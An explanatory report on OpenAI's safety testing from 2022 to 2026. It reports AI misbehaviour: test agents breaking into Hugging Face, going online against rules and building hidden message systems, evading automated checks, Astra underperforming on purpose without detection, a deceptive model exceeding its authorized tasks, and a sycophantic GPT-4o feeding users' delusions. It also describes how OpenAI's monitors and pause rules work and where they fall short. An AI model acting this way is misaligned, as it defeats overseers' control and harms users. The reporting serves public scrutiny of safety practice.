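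The newer document sets a much lower bar for harm, covering risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also brings back manipulation as a risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control over a model. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The top level for cyberattacks repeats the older framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, so much of the newer framework seems to put existing tests into a form that regulators can use.

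It does add some obligations. OpenAI must write a report on each covered model and consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable ones. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, which might happen often at OpenAI's pace. It may also run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, which partly answers Adler's complaint about small changes, but these are optional. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until it has added protections.

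Changes to these rules are also more visible, because OpenAI must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Its legal staff oversee the changes, and the company reassesses the whole framework at least once a year. In Europe, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has its own oversight role, so the Safety and Security Committee is no longer the only board-level body involved. But the company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does under its voluntary rules.

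### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls the approach behind these procedures iterative deployment. It releases increasingly capable models in steps, watches how people use each one, and applies what it learns to the next. Its reasoning, like Turley's about ChatGPT, is that some of a model's abilities and risks appear only in use. OpenAI would rather discover these in today's models than all at once in a much more powerful one. The Preparedness Framework also lists gradual release to wider groups, with careful monitoring, as one possible safeguard.

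OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives the company's best example of its checks. Staff had limited access to a model trained to work on long tasks, and it failed in ways that the tests before its internal release had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions as well as single ones. It then restored limited access. The company concluded that tests should resemble real use, including the length of the tasks. An employee who posts as roon thought it was a good sign for safety that OpenAI had taken down a well-loved system even though this slowed the company somewhat.

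Mowshowitz agreed that the pause was good news, but worried that such a basic precaution counted as news. He argued that learning from failures works if a company looks for their common cause. He thinks that if it only patches each failure as it appears, the underlying problem will return in a more dangerous model.

In March 2025, Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" about GPT-2, an early text generator that it had held back and then released in stages in 2019. He was responding to *How we think about safety and alignment*, a new post in which OpenAI restated its philosophy. According to Fortune (2025), he feared that the post tilted the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, which would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to wait.

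OpenAI's own rules partly support his point. Its Preparedness Framework tracks a risk only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A company can't learn gradually from a harm like that, so the framework is best understood as the exception to iterative deployment. For the worst risks, OpenAI is supposed to have safeguards ready before the harm has ever happened.

### The safety work French-Owen saw

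French-Owen saw many people at OpenAI working on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, abuse, self-harm, bio-weapons, attempts to manipulate political biases, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. He said theoretical risks, such as power-seeking and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, got less attention, though some people did work on them.

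French-Owen's division between practical and theoretical risks doesn't match the framework's categories. Of the risks he called practical, only bio-weapons is among the framework's three tracked areas, and rapid self-improvement, which he called theoretical, is another. Most of the work he described therefore probably took place outside the formal process for severe risks. Putting many people on everyday harms makes sense because a service with hundreds of millions of users meets them all the time. But the size of that effort is little guide to how much time OpenAI gives its tests for rarer disasters, and he gave no numbers for either.

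His complaint that most of this work goes unpublished is partly out of date. By December 2026 OpenAI had described its methods in several long posts. One of them, *How we measure alignment* (2026), covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to find hidden faults, and discusses where each method falls short. Outsiders still depend on what OpenAI chooses to publish.

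### What careful testing needs

Testers need time with the final checkpoint, the saved version of the model that users will get, because further training can change how a model behaves and results from an earlier version may not hold. OpenAI's tests are meant to approximate the full ability of the version it plans to release, but the framework sets no minimum number of days for them. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use it. Rushed tests tend to miss more of a model's abilities and so make it look safer than it is, which is why former staff and outside testers have objected to reported cuts in testing time.

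Automated tests can run overnight, but laboratory studies and attempts to break into a hardened browser also need specialists. A model may hide what it can do. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform on purpose, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, but it still makes a reassuring test score harder to interpret.

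Finally, someone must have the power to delay a launch. At OpenAI, the chief executive and the board have that power, and the company's leaders have delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. The evidence in that case was dramatic, but a tester who wants two more weeks to look into one odd result would have to persuade the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose.

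## Was safety testing shortened or overruled to meet launch dates?

Since 2022, people who worked on safety at OpenAI have complained several times that a model reached users before anyone had tested it properly. Sometimes the company cut testing short to meet a launch date. At other times the testers had enough time but measured the wrong things, or someone raised a concern and the company launched anyway. More testing time would help only if the tests could detect the fault and someone was willing to act on the result.

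### The test in India, 2022

In 2021, before OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework, it set up a review process with Microsoft, its main investor, and the two companies ran it through a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, they agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in another product.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine without first getting the board's approval. In the article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he said Microsoft quietly began the tests in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed the new version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said the board learned of the tests from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing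 to stop a wider release.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied this, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he told the Times that Microsoft had looked further and found a small Bing test that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though it approved the test later. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft, which had the most reason to deny his main point, eventually conceded it.

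OpenAI's own directors apparently learned of the episode late. Shortly before they fired Altman in November 2023, they found that he "had not been forthcoming with them" about several issues, including a breach of the safety board's protocols, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* names the deployment in India as one of the red flags that led to the firing. Musk lost that lawsuit in 2026, but the verdict doesn't settle what happened in India, because the dispute was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding vision, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

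None of these accounts mentions a launch date that Microsoft was trying to meet. The test was small, and waiting for approval would probably have done little harm. Microsoft seems to have skipped the review because nothing forced it to wait. By Kokotajlo's account, the board didn't object strongly once it found out. OpenAI's current rules require a full review before any frontier model leaves the company, which would presumably cover a partner's trial.

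### GPT-4o's test week, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 13 May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework, then five months old. Two months after the launch, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week.

Three people, who spoke to The Post anonymously because they feared retaliation, said that some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could meet a launch date its leaders had set. The company invited employees to a launch party for GPT-4o before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Employees had expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

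OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. A representative of the Preparedness team, who spoke anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed".

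The representative also explained how the team had prepared:

- In April he talked to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
- A few weeks before the launch, the team began rehearsing so that it could start as soon as the model arrived.
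- It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- It warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyze the results.

OpenAI prepared more than "afterthought" suggests. The fallback plan was sensible, since it gave OpenAI something to release if the final version failed. But it also meant OpenAI would use the tests to choose which version to release on the chosen day, when it could have used them to decide whether to launch at all. The warning to the Safety Advisory Group is more worrying, because the group's job was to think about the evidence, which it couldn't rehearse.

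Other reports give a slightly different length, such as nine days in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). The two figures could easily describe the same period if only one includes the analysis.

In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to show GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, which opened the day after the launch. It also reported that an analysis completed after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's report on GPT-4o, published that August, rated persuasion a borderline "medium" risk, a level at which the company's rules allowed release. OpenAI might therefore have released the model even with more time for testing, but it did not publish its evidence until nearly three months after the launch.

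GPT-4o is the clearest case of a deadline shortening safety tests, because OpenAI and its critics agree on almost every fact, though they disagree about whether a week of testing was enough. Nobody has shown that the tests missed a catastrophic capability.

### Jan Leike's resignation, May 2024

Within days of the GPT-4o launch, Jan Leike announced that he was leaving OpenAI. On 17 May he explained on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) treated this as a charge against the whole company. His criticism carried weight because he had led the superalignment team.

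Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He did not say that a deadline had cut short any particular test. OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, a promise The Obsolete Newsletter describes as unkept. His complaint was therefore mostly about research into future models, which can lack resources for years without delaying a launch. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

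William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, described safety work as repeatedly "rushed and not very solid" because a product had to ship on time. He said this in a podcast interview that the Washington Post quoted. Because he left three months before GPT-4o came out, he must have been describing earlier launches. His account makes it harder to dismiss the rushed testing of GPT-4o as an isolated case, although he gave the Post's readers no specific test or number to check.

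### What has changed since 2024

Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future, and the Preparedness representative said the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the company can now take longer. In August 2026, it spent more than three weeks deciding whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had also paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. A month later it cancelled a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

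The people and teams have changed almost completely. OpenAI broke up Leike's team in 2024 and its AGI readiness team that October, when the latter's leader, Miles Brundage, left. Gizmodo reported that the company disbanded another group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. That month OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to head preparedness, and Altman said the hire would help him sleep better. The 2024 accounts are therefore poor evidence of how today's testers work. But the turnover also means that few of the people who decided never to repeat the GPT-4o week are still there to hold the company to that decision.

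The improvement was not steady. Within a year of GPT-4o's release, testers were complaining again about the testing schedule for a more capable model, which was possibly even shorter.

### Days for o3, April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked on such tests, at OpenAI or for outside groups, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). They said such tests normally took several months.

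The model was o3, which OpenAI released five days later. Windows Central and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* both report that some testers had less than a week. City AM quotes one current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." The sources blamed competition with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

The usual comparison is with GPT-4, which had six months of testing before its release in March 2023, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. This comparison probably exaggerates how much testing time was cut. OpenAI said that it spent those six months making GPT-4 safer, so they included fixes as well as tests. By the time it tested later models, OpenAI had also learned a lot about what to look for and could reuse tests written for earlier models.

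But one GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing. If that is right, a week-long test would very likely have missed them. The faster tests of 2025 may be good at finding abilities that OpenAI already knows about, but they are less likely to reveal one that nobody has thought of, because testers tend to find those by trying odd things for a long time.

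The Financial Times raised two further problems, besides the number of days spent on testing. OpenAI had committed to testing how dangerous a model could become if someone fine-tuned it, or trained it further, for a harmful purpose such as making a virus more transmissible. This takes special data, expert help and a lot of computing power. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini described how GPT-4o performed on one biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for the newer models.

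Second, testers often worked on checkpoints from before OpenAI had finished training the model. A former technical employee called it bad practice to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Johannes Heidecke, who then led safety systems at OpenAI, responded that automated tests had made evaluation more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation does make it crude to compare days of testing with months, but it doesn't help much with the fine-tuning work.

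Eight witnesses from inside and outside the company support the claim that competition shortened the tests, which makes it better supported than most anonymous reports. OpenAI did not deny that the schedule had shrunk. The witnesses' accounts don't establish that OpenAI released o3 with a danger that longer testing would have found.

### The sycophancy update, April 2025

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that the company withdrew it within days. The best source is OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which says that besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

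#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. It calls these mainline updates, and each combines many small training changes that engineers have tested separately.

Later in this training, the model writes answers to sample requests and receives a score for each, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The weight of each signal affects the model's final behavior, so adding a new signal can change that behavior even if the others stay the same.

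For the April update, OpenAI made changes meant to better incorporate user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

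A made-up example shows how separate tests could miss this. Suppose the main signal takes two points off a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds three-quarters of a point. With any one change, the flattering answer still loses 1.25 points. With all three, it gains a quarter of a point, and training begins to encourage flattery. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its signals, but it described the same pattern, in which each change had looked beneficial by itself and the combination may have led training to favor flattery.

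#### What the tests found

OpenAI ran several checks on the finished update before release. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good.

The company then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing how often they clicked thumbs up or down, which answers they preferred side by side, and how they used the product. They seemed to like the new version. But the test was bound to be weak at detecting flattery because it relied on users' approval, which OpenAI had just trained the model partly to increase.

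Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, an exercise OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy or these related problems.

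The formal safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm a malicious user might try to do. They also covered answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide. A model could pass all of them and still agree too readily with an ordinary, unhappy person.

#### The decision to launch

OpenAI said that some expert testers had a bad feeling about an update, but it launched the update anyway because the test results were good and users in the trial had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

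The company wrote "we" throughout and named no person or committee. The Safety Advisory Group probably had no part in the decision, since this was an update to an existing model and the group deals with severe risks. In November 2025 the New York Times reported, citing employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had found the new version too eager to validate users, but that people in the trial were more likely to come back to it each day, and the company gave that result more weight. If so, somebody overruled the testers in the ordinary sense, though they had not formally tried to block the launch and may not have been able to.

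OpenAI mentions no deadline. It didn't announce the update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it could have spent another week asking the testers what bothered them. If anything, that makes the decision look worse than the one over GPT-4o a year earlier, because no rival's conference was approaching. The company needed a test for sycophancy, or a rule that a tester's unease was reason enough to wait, because running the same tests for longer would not have helped.

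#### How it came back out

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Staff watched the early reactions for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to ChatGPT before each conversation, which reduced the worst of the effect. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

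The whole episode therefore lasted about five days. OpenAI recovered quickly, partly because its engineers usually make releases easy to reverse. But the release had gone from its first users to everyone in about a day. A slower rollout might have let OpenAI hear the complaints while most people were still using the old version.

OpenAI promised new rules in early May:

- Problems with a model's behavior, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch. OpenAI committed to this even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good.
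- Tests before a launch now include sycophancy.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Hands-on testing will count for more in the final decision.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first rule is the most important because it addresses the choice that OpenAI got wrong. Its effect depends on managers, who still judge whether an impression is serious enough. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, found the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails.

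OpenAI also wrote that its tests would not catch everything, and that real use would keep revealing subtler problems. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, later attacked this idea. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. In an Atlantic essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that learning by trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing along with the models' abilities. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarized his essay as a criticism of a fast-paced culture. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson was there for both GPT-4o's test week and the sycophancy update, and his objection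 fits the update better, since OpenAI's mistake there was deciding to let the public find the fault.

#### Harm to users

The update could have harmed users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg test in which someone posed as a person with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

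Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) examined the update that July, after a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about users whose conversations with ChatGPT had sent them into delusions. In November, the Times reported that it had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

Not all of this can be blamed on the five days in April. Some of the cases began earlier, and one man in Hill's article started his long conversations about whether reality was a simulation in May, after OpenAI had restored the old model. The update probably worsened a tendency GPT-4o already had, so withdrawing it didn't end the problem. The withdrawal may also have made the problem look more like a single bad release than it was.

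OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to see how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and said this had not been a primary focus. The tests that staff hurried through in May 2024 checked whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks, so OpenAI would have learned little about lonely users even if the tests had run longer.

### The open-weight model of July 2025

A few months later OpenAI did postpone a launch for more safety tests. The model was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download it, run it on their own computers and train it further. On 11 July 2025 Altman wrote on X that the company had planned to release it the following week but needed time for the tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that he didn't know how long this would take. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

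After the sycophancy update, OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because the model ran on its own servers. It can't undo this open-weight launch the same way, because it can't remove copies from other people's machines or monitor what they do. A determined user can also train away the model's refusals.

OpenAI released two versions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. In the meantime it published research in which its staff did what an attacker might do and fine-tuned the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They found that it still did not reach the High level in either. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work, and outside experts commented on the method. In April, the Financial Times had found that this sort of fine-tuning test was missing for newer models.

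Altman's announcement is the only evidence of his motive, and safety may not have been his only reason. OpenAI had already postponed the model once, in June, when he said its researchers had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for. In the week of the second delay, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model that would have invited comparisons. But OpenAI did run the extra tests and publish the results, so safety was at least part of the reason.

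The delay shows that an OpenAI launch date can move when the chief executive wants it to. This date was fairly easy to move, because the model was free and less capable than the ones OpenAI sold, and in June Altman had promised it only for later in the summer, which is when it arrived. Moving GPT-4o to the week after Google's conference would have been a harder test of the company's willingness to delay.

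## Did OpenAI slow down in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI shut down a well-known product, paused part of its training for safety reasons and cancelled a finished model, but it also released the most capable models it had ever sold.

### Fewer products

The product cuts came first. The code red of December 2025 had only postponed projects. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that side projects were distracting them and that the company had to concentrate on coding tools and business customers, according to The Wall Street Journal. Later that month OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video app.

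Second-hand accounts of what a leader told staff can be exaggerated, but OpenAI acted publicly on this message. The account also fits Choudhry's remarks the same month about "unshipping" features.

Staff could still start almost anything after the order. Choudhry said that March that most ideas still came from below. An engineer could build a prototype without asking anyone, and Codex had made that easier than ever. The cuts mattered later, when a product needed a permanent team and a share of the company's processors. OpenAI dropped Sora even though it had already launched, which is the hard part at most companies. Projects that didn't help programmers, businesses or ChatGPT were now much less likely to last.

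Having fewer products doesn't make a company slower. OpenAI could use the people and processors that Sora no longer needed to speed up other work, which was presumably the point. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its first public warning about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the same round of tests had found big advances in both coding and cybersecurity. The two skills overlap heavily, since someone who is good at finding faults in a program already has most of the skill needed to exploit them. By concentrating on coding, OpenAI was probably also speeding up the ability that would worry its testers most.

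### Warnings before the July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI has since published an unusually detailed calendar of the weeks before, which lets readers trace several warnings through the company to where each one stopped.

In the earliest known warning, months before the incident, two employees e-mailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper's reporters had seen the messages, so this account is better documented than most anonymous testimony about OpenAI. It is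 also the clearest evidence from 2026 that a launch date outweighed a safety concern.

The two employees were right about the gap. OpenAI had built monitors that read a model's chain of thought, and it ran them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not run them on the tests that went wrong in July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve those monitors.

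Pressure to release models on time can't explain everything, though, because the model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

The next warning came in late May, when an internal team watching the models saw agents going online against the rules of their tests and leaving messages for one another. The runs continued, and OpenAI did not name the team in its summary or explain whom it told.

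On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the same improvised message system. The on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They were the first people known to have considered stopping it, and their reasons are not public. On-call staff mostly deal with failing services, and nothing had failed yet, so an alert about a test that was behaving oddly but still running may not have looked like an emergency.

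By 4 July, a week later, the agents were so active that they knocked out a shared internal service, and on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team blocked the weakness it knew about, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, then let the hacking tests resume. The leaders in charge of the response did not know that the agents had built a message system, or why it mattered that they were communicating with one another. They treated the problem as a security hole in one service and repaired it competently. The rebuild happened to erase the agents' messages, but on 8 July, the day the repaired service came back, the agents were exchanging messages again.

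Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised a new alarm on 19 July, its staff connected it to the break-in the next day, and the company publicly admitted its part on 21 July. The admission came more than three weeks after the on-call staff had let the test run, and about eight weeks after the internal team's first sighting.

OpenAI therefore already had the knowledge it needed on 5 July. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit groups that study AI risk, investigated the incident separately and found that the agents had evaded automated security checks but had put less effort into avoiding people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. That fits the timeline, in which people noticed the behavior twice in five weeks and the failure came afterward.

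OpenAI has not explained why the May sighting never reached the people who needed it, and in August it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the signals. Its technical report, as quoted by Axios, does acknowledge that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post published the same day says "should have". The blog post's wording is a much more serious admission, because "could have" leaves open whether the delay was due to bad luck or bad practice.

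### The August pauses

OpenAI paused every research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet as soon as it understood what had happened. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

A second alarm followed within three weeks. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra under its Preparedness Framework. By the next day, the warning had reached the top of the company and OpenAI had told the public. According to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. This warning had a defined threshold to trigger it, unlike the strange behavior in May.

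On 18 August, OpenAI described its wider response:

- It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, while it strengthened its research systems and attacked them to look for weaknesses.
- Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. In the meantime it was training and testing at a smaller scale, to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.
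- It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. For Astra, the rule covered any use with tools at all.
- A "significant number" of other jobs remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. Safety research was first in the queue.

Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to reconcile with its own 26 August post, which presented them as a response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's abilities. Both causes were probably real. The framework's rule for Critical models would have forced OpenAI to act in August even without the break-in.

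The pause was also narrow, covering one stage of training for one group of models for two weeks. OpenAI didn't announce any pause in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The hold on the largest run may have slowed OpenAI more, since the company gave no date for restarting it.

The monitoring rules are likely to matter longer than the pause. Detectors first check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any reasoning they can read, and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models being monitored. That is a significant demand at a company where researchers bargain for processors, and it grows with every new test the rules cover.

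The rule about alerts deals most directly with what went wrong in June. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages the safety, security and research teams together and expects them to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test.

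An hour is a long time for software that can act in seconds, but it would have been soon enough in July, when much of the activity at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours, according to The Next Web. A bigger weakness is that the rule still depends on tired people being willing to interrupt a colleague's experiment, possibly at night or over a false alarm. OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, and that it eventually wants runs to shut down automatically in the most severe cases.

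OpenAI had gone some way toward that by November. Its 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarized the research rules in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Training now takes place without an internet connection, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, though that doesn't include the time the company would take to notice a problem. The behavior that an internal team saw in late May, and that nobody stopped, is now supposed to end a run automatically.

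Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, did not join it in pausing. Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The timing was awkward, because Anthropic had also disclosed that its models hacked into real systems during tests. In February it had also weakened its earlier promise to pause development, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) pointed out. By then both companies were describing their approach as "pacing", a term that still allows a company to release a model every few weeks.

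### Three Astra models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning about the model and two days after rating it Critical, the company's highest risk level. That was a delay, but a short one for a model with that rating.

In August OpenAI made monitoring one of its main defenses, but in September it released Astra, a model on which part of that defense worked less well. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cited Astra's skill at avoiding monitors as a reason for concern. One of OpenAI's safety researchers had studied why the chain of thought had become less useful for monitoring in models of Astra's class. The detectors that look at a model's internal activity may make up for some of the loss, since they don't rely on what the model writes.

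OpenAI had strong commercial reasons not to wait longer. It and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, in what could be record listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Investors want fast growth, although they also have reason to fear a repeat of what happened in July.

OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

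GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence from 2026 that a test result can override a launch date at OpenAI. With Astra, the company had a dramatic finding about hacking and a rule that required it to act. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the problem was the model's character, as it had been with the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025. After GPT-4o, OpenAI promised that such faults could block a launch, and in this case they apparently did.

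The cancellation affected customers less than it might seem to have, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra. They lost an improvement rather than a product they were using. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In three months OpenAI had planned three Astra models and released two, and the gap between releases grew from about a month to two months or more. OpenAI said in its November post that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The release dates support that, but they show a slowdown of weeks.

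OpenAI may have slowed down more in research, where outsiders can see less. It published guidelines for the written safety arguments it wants before a major training run continues on the same day that news of the cancellation broke. OpenAI called full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". If the company enforces even a weaker version, a researcher who needs a big run will have to satisfy more than the two leaders who hand out processors. That would change daily work in Research much more than a two-week pause did.

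### What staff thought in the autumn

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They alleged that the company had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

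Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but the three had worked close to the events of the summer. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the July incident, Balesni also helped investigate it, and Wang helped lead the work on safety cases. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council, they wrote that they were not the source of a press leak and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

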